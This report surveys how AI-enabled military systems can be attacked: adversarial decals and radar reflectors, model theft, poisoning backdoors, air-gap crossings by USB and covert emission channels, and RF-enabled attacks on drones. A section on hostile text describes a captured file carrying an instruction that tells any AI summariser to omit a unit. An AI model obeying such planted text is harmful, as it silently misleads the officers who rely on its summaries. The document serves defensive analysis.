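The double bars mean the size of the change, and e is the largest size allowed. The attacker wants a change within that limit that makes the model give a different answer. If e is two brightness steps on a scale of 0 to 255, no pixel changes by more than two steps. A person would see the same tank in the original and altered images, but the model might label the altered one "truck".

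Tiny changes to an image can fool the model because its answer depends on thousands of pixels at once. Each change may lower the score for "tank" only slightly, but together they can lower it a lot. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which way to change each pixel. Someone without a copy can do the calculation on a similar model, and the result may carry over. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) said that this weakness was prevalent in neural networks and had "no known solution", although training on deceptive examples reduced it somewhat.

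Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, gives the example of altering drone imagery to disguise a mobile missile launcher. An attacker would need access to the drone's computers or data link to alter the image file. Soldiers on the ground can only alter the launcher, perhaps by fixing a printed pattern to its roof. The pattern can be as conspicuous as they like, but it has to fit on the roof and work in whatever frames the drone records.

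An adversarial decal is much weaker when it has to work on frames the attacker hasn't seen. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested this with simulated aerial images. The main target was a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle, and the attack was a two-metre decal on the vehicle's upper surface. When the pattern was designed for one known frame, with no limits on its colours, the model missed 47 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the decal. When the pattern had to work across many vehicles and views, the model missed only 6.5 per cent of them, and 3 per cent when the colours also had to be printable. A picture of a vehicle vanishing from a model's output therefore means little unless you know whether the attacker had the frame in advance.

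The decal was also less effective from greater heights. Seen from nearly overhead, it succeeded 69 per cent of the time at simulated heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres, and 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. It never worked when the camera was tilted more than 60 degrees from vertical. From higher up, each pixel covers more ground and averages away the pattern's fine detail. When a pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide. A longer lens would restore some of the detail, so these heights do not apply directly to a military drone with a better camera.

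Shrestha and colleagues also tested the decals on four detectors that draw boxes around vehicles, which is closer to what the notional drone does. The decals fooled these detectors at most 2.6 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal of the same size did.

They then printed a decal, applied it to two die-cast model vehicles and photographed the vehicles with and without it. The decal failed in all 21 trials at heights within the simulated range. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as 13 per cent, which is consistent with the 12 per cent found in simulation.

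Full-size outdoor tests have had more success, but the main one is older. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patterns on and around three cars and filmed them from about 40 and 60 metres above. The patterns reduced the detector's average confidence that a car was present by 25 to 80 per cent. The effect was strongest on a white car in shade at one site, and nearly the weakest on the same car in sunlight at the other. The researchers had full access to the detector when they designed the patterns.

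*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) adds new computer tests, but its outdoor results repeat the figures of Du and colleagues, so the two papers count as one field trial. In the computer tests, strips placed around a car worked better than a pattern on its roof. Outdoors, the roof pattern worked better, probably because small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint matter more for strips on the ground than for a pattern that moves with the car.

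Woo and Lee also simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light. These made the roof pattern somewhat less effective, reducing its effect on the detector's confidence from 73 to 64 per cent. But they weakened the detector more, cutting its accuracy on cars with no pattern from 56 to 34 on a scale of 100. In clear images, a random roof pattern cut accuracy from 56 to 20, and the designed one cut it to 6. Much of the damage therefore came from simply covering the roof, which is a point in favour of ordinary netting.

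A drone also records many video frames, so a decal has to keep working from one frame to the next. If a decal hid a vehicle in 69 per cent of frames and the frames were independent, it would hide the vehicle in ten consecutive frames only about 2 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher because successive frames resemble one another. A second sensor makes hiding the vehicle harder still, since colours printed to fool a daylight camera may have no effect on a thermal camera that detects a warm engine.

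### Radio signals and radar images

Models can also classify radio signals. Kunertova expects militaries to use them to separate signals from noise and to flag unusual transmissions for people to examine. In an evasion attack on such a classifier, x is the signal the receiver picks up and d is a weak transmission the attacker adds to it. A successful attack might make the classifier mistake a drone's control link for civilian traffic. This may take much less power than noise jamming, because the attacker only has to change the classifier's answer rather than drown out the signal.

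In early experiments in the late 2010s, researchers mostly added the perturbation d to the signal inside a computer. In a real attack, d travels to the receiver along its own path, which changes its strength and timing, and it has to combine with a signal the attacker does not control. Later researchers included that path in their calculations, because attacks that ignore it may not work over the air.

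Research on radar images has also moved from altering image files towards attacks that someone could carry out physically. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite. People find these pictures hard to interpret and rely more on software. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that this gives an attacker less reason to be subtle.

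Lemeire and colleagues simulated an attack that uses corner reflectors, metal shapes that send radar waves strongly back towards their source. Earlier simulations had assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle, but Lemeire and colleagues searched for reflector positions that would work from many angles. They found that four reflectors on and around a vehicle fooled a recognition model 69.1 per cent of the time. They had full access to the model, and they state that nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack on a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) system.

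A jammer might eventually do the same job as the reflectors. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed an attack that weakens part of the radar image while limiting the energy it uses. They matched the attack to what electronic jamming can do to a signal and see strong potential for physical use, but the work is still some way from a test against a flying radar.

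### Theft of the model or its data

The most direct way to steal a model is to copy its file, for example from a crashed drone. An attacker who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs can train an imitation on those outputs. This is easier with a language model on a headquarters network than with a drone's detector, because an enemy rarely sees the detector's outputs.

A stolen model makes evasion easier. The outdoor car tests and the radar simulation both assumed that the attacker already had a copy, and results from Shrestha and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a copy helps. They designed decals for two related models and tested each decal on both. On the first model, the decal designed for it had a success rate 15.2 percentage points higher than an ordinary decal's, while the decal designed for the other model had a rate 6.0 points higher. On the second model, the decal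 designed for it gained 5.6 points over an ordinary decal, and the other gained 3.2.

These figures come from single runs. An attacker does not always need a copy of the target model. The decals worked best on a model that played no part in their design, although that model was also bad at finding vehicles without decals.

A thief may also try to learn what the model was trained on. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an attacker can sometimes infer whether a given image was among them. The model's list of labels can also reveal intelligence. For example, if an enemy recovers a drone whose model has a label for the enemy's own secret prototype, they learn that someone has photographed it. Saltini warns that such attacks could expose classified training data and help attackers find further ways to fool the model.

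### Hostile instructions in text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of text, and no fixed rule in the model keeps the two apart. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document, web page or message so that the model will follow it. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to get the text into its input. Intelligence staff collect the enemy's documents as part of their job, which gives the enemy an easy way to do this.

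For example, a brigade might use a decision-support system to summarise captured files. The enemy could leave behind a laptop containing a supply document with an instruction for any AI system processing it to omit a certain bridging unit. A human analyst who saw that line would recognise it as attempted deception and might look more closely at the unit. But the model might leave the unit out, and an officer who read only the summary would not know that anything was missing.

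Hidden instructions differ from misinformation because they only work if a model processes them. A false report about a bridge, for example, can fool a person as well as a model.

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the model's permissions. A model that only writes summaries can mislead its readers, but one that can also search databases and send messages could leak secrets. Any authorised user of the US Army's 2025 command prototype could open all the data on it, so an AI assistant with an ordinary user's permissions could have opened it all too.

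Databases used to have a similar problem, because text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, and the database software enforces the separation. Developers train language models to treat some text only as data, but this separation is learned and sometimes fails. Most public demonstrations of prompt injection involve civilian assistants, so it is hard to say how often it would work on a military system.

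### Are these weaknesses new?

Saltini argues that AI-enabled systems are open to cyberattack in ways that traditional military platforms are not, but accepts that denial-of-service attacks and ransomware are not unique to AI. That concession narrows the apparent disagreement with Kunertova, who holds that only the consequences are new.

Kunertova has the better case if a new kind of weakness means a new route of attack. Attackers can poison data through a dishonest supplier or a stolen account, and they can steal a model as they would any other file. Evasion is not new either. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of industry, academic and government specialists, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) point out that people have been evading spam filters for decades. They do not regard the weaknesses of modern neural networks as different in kind from other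 vulnerabilities.

Saltini's case is stronger on repairs. After fixing a coding error, a programmer can show that the old attack no longer works and explain why. If engineers discover that a yellow emblem hides tanks from the drone's model, they can retrain it on correctly labelled pictures of tanks with the emblem. That emblem will probably stop working, but nobody can list the other patterns that would have the same effect. Musser and colleagues warn that fixing a model may require expensive retraining or may not be feasible, and that retraining can make the model worse on ordinary inputs. The poisoning experiments make retraining look even less dependable, because extra clean data weakened a backdoor in one study and activated a dormant one in another.

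No patch therefore removes a learned weakness, if a patch means a complete, verifiable repair. Retraining the model or adding a second sensor can still reduce the risk. Musser and colleagues expect organisations will more often keep using models with known weaknesses and try to limit the harm.

Armed forces already use training and second opinions to manage human errors they can't fully prevent, such as a lookout mistaking a wooden decoy for a tank. A second drone with the same AI model is a weaker check than a second lookout, because it tends to make the same mistake as the first, while two lookouts often make different ones.

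Saltini also argues that attacking an AI system often takes less skill than building one. This is plausible for prompt injection, which may need only a sentence, and for poisoning a language model with 250 documents. The evidence on physical evasion supports the claim less, because the researchers needed a copy of a model and considerable engineering, and their results still varied with distance, angle and light.

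Kunertova argues that foreign interference with a complex AI system can be hard to distinguish from a malfunction. If a model sometimes misses muddy tanks, its operators will not suspect an attack when it misses a tank painted to fool it. Musser and colleagues add that people disagree about what counts as an attack. Someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may be trying to evade it or may only be shielding their eyes from the sun.

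Kunertova calls it surprising that her experts ranked people as the weakest part of military AI, but the ranking fits the default passwords and ignored alarms that Pentagon testers found in older weapons. Its categories overlap, though. A contractor bribed to mislabel footage, for example, is a weakness in both people and data, so the ranking is a poor guide to which of the two to protect first.

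Her list of human weaknesses includes phishing and other manipulation, which predate AI. It also includes cognitive bias and the loss of skills as people hand tasks to machines, both of which can get worse as people rely more on a model. An officer who no longer reads the captured documents is less likely to notice that the bridging unit is missing from the summary.

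## How can a network with no internet connection be reached?

Most attacks on a model or its software start with access to a computer, and an air gap makes this access much harder. If no connection leads to the notional drone's data centre, an intruder abroad cannot try stolen passwords on it or search it for an unpatched server. Armed forces isolate many of their secret networks this way.

Footage, software updates and spare parts still have to enter an isolated network, and reports and new models have to leave it. An attacker can try to hide something in any of these transfers.

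To sabotage a machine with a plan written in advance, an attacker needs only a way into the network. To steal files, they also need a way out. Live control, in which the attacker gives an order, sees the result and gives another, requires both routes to stay usable for as long as the operation lasts.

### Ways in

USB drives are the best-documented way to reach an isolated network. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared the 17 sets of malicious software then publicly known to target such networks, some of them built 15 years apart. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap and attacked computers running Windows. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature, which can start a program when someone inserts a drive. Over the previous ten years, Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files. But someone has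 to carry patches to isolated computers by hand, so these computers can stay vulnerable long after connected ones have been updated.

Maintenance computers pose a similar risk. A technician who services the drone's ground station may plug in a laptop that was on a hotel's Wi-Fi the night before. Any malware the laptop picked up there could then spread to the ground station, even though the station has no internet connection.

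A supplier can put harmful code or hardware into equipment before the owner isolates it. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* cites cases that the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, said may have been failed attempts to do this to critical weapons. Nobody has confirmed the cases publicly.

Insiders can reach an isolated network because they already have permission to be near it. *DiskFiltration*, a paper on leaking data through hard-drive noise, lists malicious insiders, stolen credentials and physical access as ways to infect such a network. After a warning from India's air force chief in November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026) described insiders as a threat to the country's isolated defence networks. An insider may also do harm unintentionally, for example by charging a phone from a classified computer.

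A cross-domain solution is the official way to pass data between networks of different secrecy levels. Its hardware and software block any data the rules forbid. A network with one of these is no longer strictly air-gapped, but its owner may still treat it as isolated. Weapons in the field can also be reached through their own antennas.

### The 2008 infection and Stuxnet

In 2008 malware known as Agent.BTZ spread through US military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, made the case public in 2010 and said a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive that someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The Pentagon temporarily banned removable drives. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, says the Pentagon's embarrassment lasted fourteen months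 and began with a trip to buy flash drives at a nearby stall. The two accounts are compatible, since a spy could infect drives before they go on sale.

Lynn described the program as poised to hand operational plans to an enemy, not as having done so. The case is therefore good evidence that malware can get into a classified network, but weaker evidence that secrets got out. It is also unclear who was responsible. ESET notes that some researchers attribute Agent.BTZ to Turla, a spying group that several governments link to Russia, while others are unconvinced.

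In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that did physical damage at its target, the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant's control computers had no internet connection. Investigators traced the earliest known infections to a few Iranian companies, including suppliers of industrial control equipment, so the worm probably reached the plant on a contractor's drive or laptop.

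Once inside, Stuxnet caused damage only if it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. At Natanz it changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing the operators normal readings it had recorded earlier. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time, although outside analysts can only infer how many the worm broke. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

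Stuxnet's developers wrote the attack plan into the program, so they didn't need to control it live, but they had to know the plant's equipment in detail beforehand. They also could not easily recall the worm, and it spread to roughly 100,000 computers, most of them unrelated to uranium enrichment.

### GoldenJackal's two-way courier

Spies usually want to look around before choosing what to take, which requires data to travel both into and out of the network. In October 2024 ESET described how a group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to carry data both ways. The group had attacked isolated computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024.

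ESET's reconstruction of the embassy attack runs as follows:

1. Malware on an internet-connected office computer copied itself onto any USB drive that someone inserted, probably disguised as a folder.
2. An employee carried the drive to an isolated computer and opened the false folder, which started the malware there.
3. The malware wrote a description of the isolated computer onto the drive.
4. When the drive returned to the office computer, malware there sent the description to the attackers' server and received programs to run on the isolated machine.
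5. On the drive's next trip, the isolated computer ran those programs without anyone clicking on anything.

The attackers relied on the embassy's own staff to carry orders and results on a drive, so they had to wait for someone to move it. If they issued an order on Monday and nobody carried the drive across until Friday, the order ran on Friday, and the result came back when someone carried the drive back.

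Parts of this account are inferred. ESET did not learn how the group first infected the office computer, and it never saw the component that copied files from the isolated computer to the drive. It did find a program on the connected side that collected files from the drive, which implies that something had put them there. ESET does not attribute the group to any state.

About half of the 17 older toolsets could only carry data out. Their developers had to decide in advance which files to steal and could not correct a mistake. A few of the 17 did not involve an internet-connected computer, which suggests that the attackers had someone on site to prepare the drive and collect it afterwards.

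Attackers still use removable drives to carry data into and out of air-gapped networks. Briefly's *North Korean APT Targets Air-Gapped Systems in Recent Campaign* summarises a campaign from December 2025 in which North Korean hackers did so.

### A disputed case in Japan

The most recent military case is from Japan, and accounts of it differ. In June 2026 the newspaper Nikkei reported, from leaked documents, that Japan's army had used counterfeit USB drives carrying China-linked malware. Cluley (2026), in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*, writes that the army used the drives for nearly a year. According to CyberInsider's account of the Nikkei report, the malware affected more than 50 computers, some of them used for classified command and control. Staff at a regional headquarters found the malware in February 2025 after one of them noticed a computer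 running slowly.

The army published its own findings on 15 September 2026. A soldier had brought in the drive against the rules, and the headquarters had registered it as official equipment during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake (三村, 2026, *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明*). Soldiers used it from April 2024, including on systems separated from the internet, and skipped the virus scan that the rules required for each use. The army could not establish where the drive came from.

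The defence ministry describes the malware as an old-fashioned type that only copies itself, and says it found no theft, no outside communication and no spread to other systems. It has not confirmed the link to China. CNA's *日自衛隊隨身碟藏中國病毒* (2026) reported that the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, had acknowledged the missed checks in June and denied any real effect on the systems.

The ministry has an interest in playing the incident down, but its account is plausible because a lot of old malware still circulates on cheap drives. Both versions agree that an unapproved drive was used in isolated military computers for about ten months, and that it was discovered because a computer slowed down, although the required scans should have caught it. A more careful attacker would have avoided slowing the computer down.

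### Stray emissions and hidden transmitters

A working computer gives off radio waves, magnetic fields, heat, light and sound. Some of these emissions reveal data even when the computer has no malware. Since the 1980s, researchers have shown that a suitable receiver can reconstruct the picture on a screen from the radio waves the screen emits. To prevent such leaks, armed forces shield sensitive equipment and rooms under standards known as TEMPEST.

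Malware can turn the same emissions into a covert channel by varying them on purpose. For example, it could make the hard drive's activity light flicker in a coded pattern that a camera outside the window records. *ODINI* (2018), a paper on magnetic leaks, sorts these channels into electromagnetic, magnetic, acoustic, thermal and optical ones. *PowerHammer* (2018) adds electric current. Malware can vary the current by changing the processor's workload, and someone tapping the power wiring can read the changes.

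Much of this research comes from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In 2014 the group presented AirHopper, malware that uses a screen cable as a weak radio transmitter and an ordinary phone as the receiver. Later, *Fansmitter* (2016) used the noise of the cooling fan, *DiskFiltration* (2016) used the noise of the hard drive, and *LED-it-GO* (2017) used the hard drive's light. These channels leak data from a computer that already contains the attacker's malware, but they can't be used to break into a clean one.

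The table shows each channel's highest data rate and how long it would take, without errors or pauses, to send a 12-character password (96 bits) and a 4-gigabyte model file (32 billion bits). A language model with 8 billion weights is about 4 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per weight.

| Channel | Medium | Distance to receiver | Highest rate | Password | 4 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
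| *LED-it-GO* | Light | Line of sight | 4,000 bits per second | Under a second | 3 months |
| *PowerHammer* | Electric current | A tap on the power cable | 1,000 bits per second | Under a second | 1 year |
| AirHopper | Radio | 7 metres | 480 bits per second | Under a second | 2 years |
| *ODINI* | Magnetic field | 1.5 metres | 40 bits per second | 2 seconds | 25 years |
| *DiskFiltration* | Sound | 2 metres | 3 bits per second | 32 seconds | 340 years |
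| *Fansmitter* | Sound | 8 metres | 0.25 bits per second | 6 minutes | 4,000 years |

Disk-light and radio channels are useful for stealing passwords but almost useless for stealing a large model, because they are so slow. A USB drive that writes 100 megabytes per second would copy a 4-gigabyte model in 40 seconds. Small models are less safe, since a 50-megabyte vehicle detector would take about 28 hours to send by disk light or ten days by radio, and an attacker with a patient accomplice might manage that.

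An attacker may need to send out only the model's encryption key, rather than the whole model. Suppose the attacker recovers a crashed drone whose model file is encrypted, and malware in the isolated data centre can read the key. A typical key is 256 bits long, so even the fan channel could send it in 17 minutes. The attacker could then decrypt the file.

The rates come from demonstrations in which the researchers controlled both the sending computer and the receiver. In a secret facility, the attacker would also have to get a receiver close enough, and many such facilities make visitors leave their phones outside. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, does not stop slowly changing magnetic fields, which is why *ODINI* used them.

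New channels keep appearing. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, October 2026) describes one that works by switching the power to a computer's USB ports, which a charging phone can detect. The attacker must also have already compromised the computer for this channel to work.

ESET's 2021 review found no publicly documented attack that used a covert channel of this kind, though it mentions alleged sightings. It sensibly advises defenders to deal with USB drives first. ESET also admits that its view is limited, because security companies learn of much malware through reports that their products send from customers' machines, and isolated machines don't send these reports.

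An attacker who hides a radio transmitter in a computer can get data out faster than one who relies on stray emissions from its cables and fans. In January 2014 the New York Times reported, from leaked documents and interviews with officials, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used such devices since at least 2008. Some were tiny circuit boards or were built into USB plugs, and they exchanged data by radio with a relay station that could be miles away. A spy, a manufacturer or an unwitting user usually had to install the device. The NSA has published nothing that would let outsiders check how well the devices worked or how often it used them. If the reporting is right, a computer with such an implant had a two-way radio connection while its owner believed it was air-gapped.

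Researchers have also proposed ways to send commands into an isolated network without an implant. *Fansmitter* mentions experiments that used electromagnetic energy in the power network, and others that shone a laser at an office scanner to send commands to malware already inside.

### Why AI means more crossings

An AI component loses value if nobody updates it, because the enemy changes its vehicles, camouflage and tactics, whereas a conventional missile can sit in a depot for a year without new software. The notional drone's engineers retrain its model every few weeks and also need new versions of the outside software that the model runs on.

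Suppose that they bring in footage once a week and updated software libraries once a month, which makes 64 inward crossings a year. A weapon with quarterly software updates has 4. If each crossing has a chance p of letting something harmful past the checks, the chance that at least one of n crossings does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is one in a thousand, the result is 0.4 per cent a year for the conventional weapon and 6 per cent for the drone. That value of p is invented, and real crossings are not independent, because a scanner that misses a piece of malware this week will probably miss it next week. But the ratio between the two results would be about the same for any small p, since the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of crossings.

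Video is also harder to check than a message that reports a vehicle's position. The message has a few fields, and a filter can reject any value outside the permitted range. With video, a filter can decode each frame and write a fresh file, which should remove code hidden in the old file's structure, provided that the decoder has no exploitable flaw. But the picture stays the same, so if the enemy has placed decoys in front of the camera to poison the next model, the owner's staff will carry images of those decoys into the data centre.

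A model file is even harder to check. A filter can confirm that the file contains no instructions, and a digital signature can confirm that nobody has changed it since the developer signed it, but neither can detect a backdoor. If someone poisoned the developer's training data, the harmful model will still have a genuine signature.

A common protection is a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction. For example, one side may have a light source and the other only a light sensor. A diode that points into a secret network stops malware from sending files back out through it. The notional drone's data centre cannot rely on a single diode, because it needs traffic in both directions. Malware could also hide stolen data in the outgoing models, since changing a few digits among billions of weights would barely affect a model's answers.

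Armed forces have begun to automate these crossings. DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, has a cross-domain solution that moves data between unclassified and classified "software factories", which are shared sets of tools for writing and testing programs. Developers can write code on the unclassified side, where they have access to outside libraries, and then send it across for classified work. This is probably safer than moving files on USB drives, because the system can apply the same checks every time and record what passed. But many projects then depend on one gateway, and a flaw in its filters would affect them all.

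### What the Pentagon's testers said about cross-domain solutions

In fiscal year 2023, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which tests US weapons and networks under realistic conditions, reviewed the Pentagon's use of cross-domain solutions. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* calls them essential for moving data between the systems that fighting depends on. DOT&E concluded that their ability to survive a cyberattack needed further evaluation and put them on its oversight list to ensure rigorous testing. It also began developing test procedures for the cross-domain solutions already in use.

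The public report found that nobody had tested these devices enough, not that they had failed. It names no product and describes no successful attack on one. The finding is still uncomfortable because these devices are the approved route between networks that are supposed to be separate.

The NSA sets design requirements for cross-domain solutions and runs a government-wide programme to test their security, according to a presentation hosted by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers. Such a programme can show that a product meets its requirements in a laboratory, but DOT&E was concerned with how the devices hold up in service, where an administrator may have loosened a filter to get an urgent file through. DOT&E has since cut back its oversight, so the testing it wanted may not have taken place.

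According to the same report, defences at the edge of the network worked at most of the commands that DOT&E assessed in 2023, but defences against an attacker who had got past them were often lacking. Once DOT&E's red teams (testers who attack a system as an enemy would) were inside, they generally succeeded. These networks were not necessarily air-gapped, but an air gap is also a defence at the edge, and staff who trust it may have less reason to watch what happens behind it.

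### How much isolation still costs an attacker

Olejnik accepts that attackers can bypass air gaps but doubts that they can keep access reliable enough to prepare and carry out an attack on a weapon. He cites a report from Saint-Cyr, the French military academy, which found that weapons have few points of entry and use unusual technologies. ESET's work partly supports him, finding that breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one and that only well-resourced spying groups are known to have built tools for it.

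Depending on a person to carry a drive into an isolated network is least reliable for attacks that have to happen at a particular time. A spy can wait a few days for someone to carry the drive across, but a commander who wants the enemy's drones to fail at dawn on Tuesday cannot depend on a clerk's routine. The commander also may not know before the attack whether the malware is still in place, because the owner may have replaced the computer.

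The point about unusual technology is weaker for AI-enabled weapons, because they use so much commercial and open-source software. All 17 toolsets in ESET's 2021 review could attack only Windows, while engineers usually train large models on Linux, so an attacker who wanted the training servers would have had to build new tools. That obstacle may not last, and the ground station's laptop may well run Windows.

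A backdoor in the model would also avoid the timing problem. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the training footage so that the drone ignores any tank with a yellow emblem. The attacker needs no further contact with the isolated data centre. On Tuesday morning their soldiers paint the emblem on the tanks, which triggers the backdoor when the drone's camera captures it.

This attack may also fail. The attackers cannot test the backdoor on the finished model unless they have a copy of it. The engineers may also retrain the model before Tuesday, which could weaken or remove the backdoor, and the attackers would not know until the drone reported their tanks.

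## How can a radio signal become a cyberattack?

The notional drone's owner can air-gap the data centre, but a drone in flight has to receive navigation signals and commands by radio. Its antennas also pick up other transmissions, so each antenna is like a network socket that anyone within range can send data to. The harm a hostile signal can do depends largely on how far it gets through the drone's software.

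### From the antenna to the controls

Suppose the ground station sends the drone a command to turn north. The radio wave causes a tiny voltage in the drone's antenna. The receiver amplifies this voltage, filters out other frequencies, and measures what is left millions of times a second. A program turns the measurements into zeros and ones. Other software finds the start of the message, repairs bits that noise has flipped, checks that the message came from the right ground station, and reads the new heading. It passes the heading over the data bus to the autopilot, which moves the rudder.

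A jamming signal gets no further than the receiver. The program that should turn the radio signal into zeros and ones receives mostly noise, so the error checks fail and no message, such as a new heading, reaches the autopilot. This may end the mission, but the link works again as soon as the jamming stops or the drone flies out of the jammer's range.

A receiver accepts a spoofed signal because it has the right form. If the signal is for navigation, the software decodes it correctly and passes a wrong position to the autopilot. Every program on the drone still works as designed. When the spoofing stops, the receiver can find the real satellites again, but the drone may be off course by then.

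An RF-enabled cyberattack goes further by changing what the software does. For example, a programmer may have set aside memory for a twenty-character name without checking that incoming names fit. A longer name then overwrites whatever is stored in the adjacent memory, and the program may crash or run instructions that arrived in the message. Some attacks don't need such a bug, because the designers left a maintenance function open to anyone who sends the right request.

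Switching off the transmitter doesn't undo such an attack. The radio's computer may need a restart, or it may keep running the attacker's code until someone reinstalls its software. If the drone's bus does not verify who sent a message, that code can send commands to components that have no antenna. The drone's AI model never processes radio signals, but an attacker who came in through the radio might still be able to stop the model or delete its detections.

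Encryption makes these attacks harder but does not rule them out. An attacker without the key cannot write a command that the drone will accept. But the receiver has to find the start of a message, repair its errors and read its header before it can check whether the sender had the key. Anyone with a transmitter can target a flaw in the code that handles those steps. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of their origin.

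The line between spoofing and a cyberattack is clear enough for a GPS receiver but not for a data link, where an enemy might insert a well-formed message reporting a nonexistent aircraft. Olson and colleagues proposed their four layers for cases like this.

### What the Pentagon's testers reported

The main official evidence is one sentence in the fiscal year 2023 report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office: "relatively simple RF-enabled cyberattacks caused critical mission disruptions".

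The finding comes from DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program, which Congress ordered in fiscal 2003 to find out whether US commands can carry out their missions under cyberattack. The programme pays for red teams in major exercises. The teams had focused mostly on ordinary computer networks, so for the radio work the programme worked with CROWS, the Air Force office responsible for protecting weapon systems against cyberattack.

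DOT&E had already reported the problem a year earlier. In its fiscal 2022 report, it wrote that its assessments, major exercises and a small number of cyber tests had revealed "major mission disruptions" that relatively simple attacks of this type could cause. It attributed the weakness to the Pentagon's cyber strategies and defences, which focused on networks that use the internet protocol, as office computers do. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon weapons tester evolving assessment of radio frequency-enabled cyberattacks* says the 2022 report made little mention of the subject. The passage is short, but its finding is nearly as strong as the one in the following year's report.

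Pentagon spokesperson Jeff Jurgensen told DefenseScoop that these attacks become more attractive to an enemy as ground networks improve, "despite the added difficulty". An attacker has to get a transmitter within range and learn how an unfamiliar radio works, which is harder than sending a deceptive email. Once they have done that, the attack itself may still be "relatively simple", because few people have tried to defend that radio against it.

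Much of the published work concerns transponders, the radios that identify an aircraft in reply to a signal from a friendly radar. DOT&E's programme held four assessment events on combat-identification transponders in fiscal 2022 and three in 2023. These events produced data on how degraded identification affects a mission, including when an enemy manipulates the messages. DOT&E then developed tools to reproduce these effects safely in aircraft flying in exercises.

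A wrong identification could lead a missile battery to fire on its own side's aircraft or to let an enemy aircraft through. It would also mislead any decision-support system that uses transponder replies to label the tracks on a commander's map. The attacker would not need access to that system or even need to know it exists.

DOT&E is also concerned about the data buses of aircraft, ships and vehicles. In its 2022 report, it names the 1553 bus, a military standard from the 1970s. One computer controls communication on this bus, and the other components act on its commands. The designers wanted the bus to keep working despite faults and electrical noise, but they assumed that every connected device belonged there, so the standard includes no check on who sent a message.

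It is unclear whether the testers ever reached a data bus by radio. In one passage of the 2023 report, DOT&E lists RF-enabled attacks and direct attacks on data buses as alternatives. In another, it lists damage from attacks on buses among the effects of RF-enabled attacks. It also describes adding "effects based on potential RF-enabled cyberattacks" to exercises, so testers may have caused some of the disruptions by reproducing what a radio attack would do to an aircraft rather than by transmitting one.

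This makes the famous sentence weaker evidence than it first appears, but the exercises may also have understated the danger. In 2022 DOT&E complained that exercise organisers seldom permitted realistic effects, because these would interfere with other training. The red teams were also short of staff and tools. DOT&E uses the same reports to argue for more red-team funding, so it has some interest in stressing the threat. But its testers worked with real military systems and reported similar results two years running, which is better evidence than there is for most public claims on this subject.

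DOT&E put the details in classified reports, one for each command and service it assessed in 2023. The public version does not identify any aircraft, radio or flaw, give the number of failed attacks, or link the disruptions to any AI component. It is good evidence that attacks through radio can disrupt missions, but it does not show how often they would succeed.

Later reports describe more testing but are vaguer about the results. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* describes a major exercise that used the transponder data and showed weaknesses in radio links as well as in ordinary networks. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes further events with CROWS on transponders, civil data links, and the tactical data links that forces use to share tracks and orders. Neither repeats the claim about critical mission disruptions. The results again went to the systems' owners in classified form,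 so the omission doesn't mean that anyone has fixed the weaknesses.

The 2025 report also lists RF-enabled cyber operations among the "non-kinetic effects" that US forces are rehearsing against an enemy's command and targeting systems. So the Pentagon thinks these attacks are worth developing for its own use.

### Steering a drone with false satellite signals

Universities have published much more detail about spoofing than the Pentagon has. In June 2012 a team led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small civilian helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was hovering on autopilot when false GPS signals, sent from more than half a kilometre away, made its receiver calculate that the drone was climbing. The autopilot descended to compensate, and a safety pilot had to take manual control shortly before the drone would have hit the ground.

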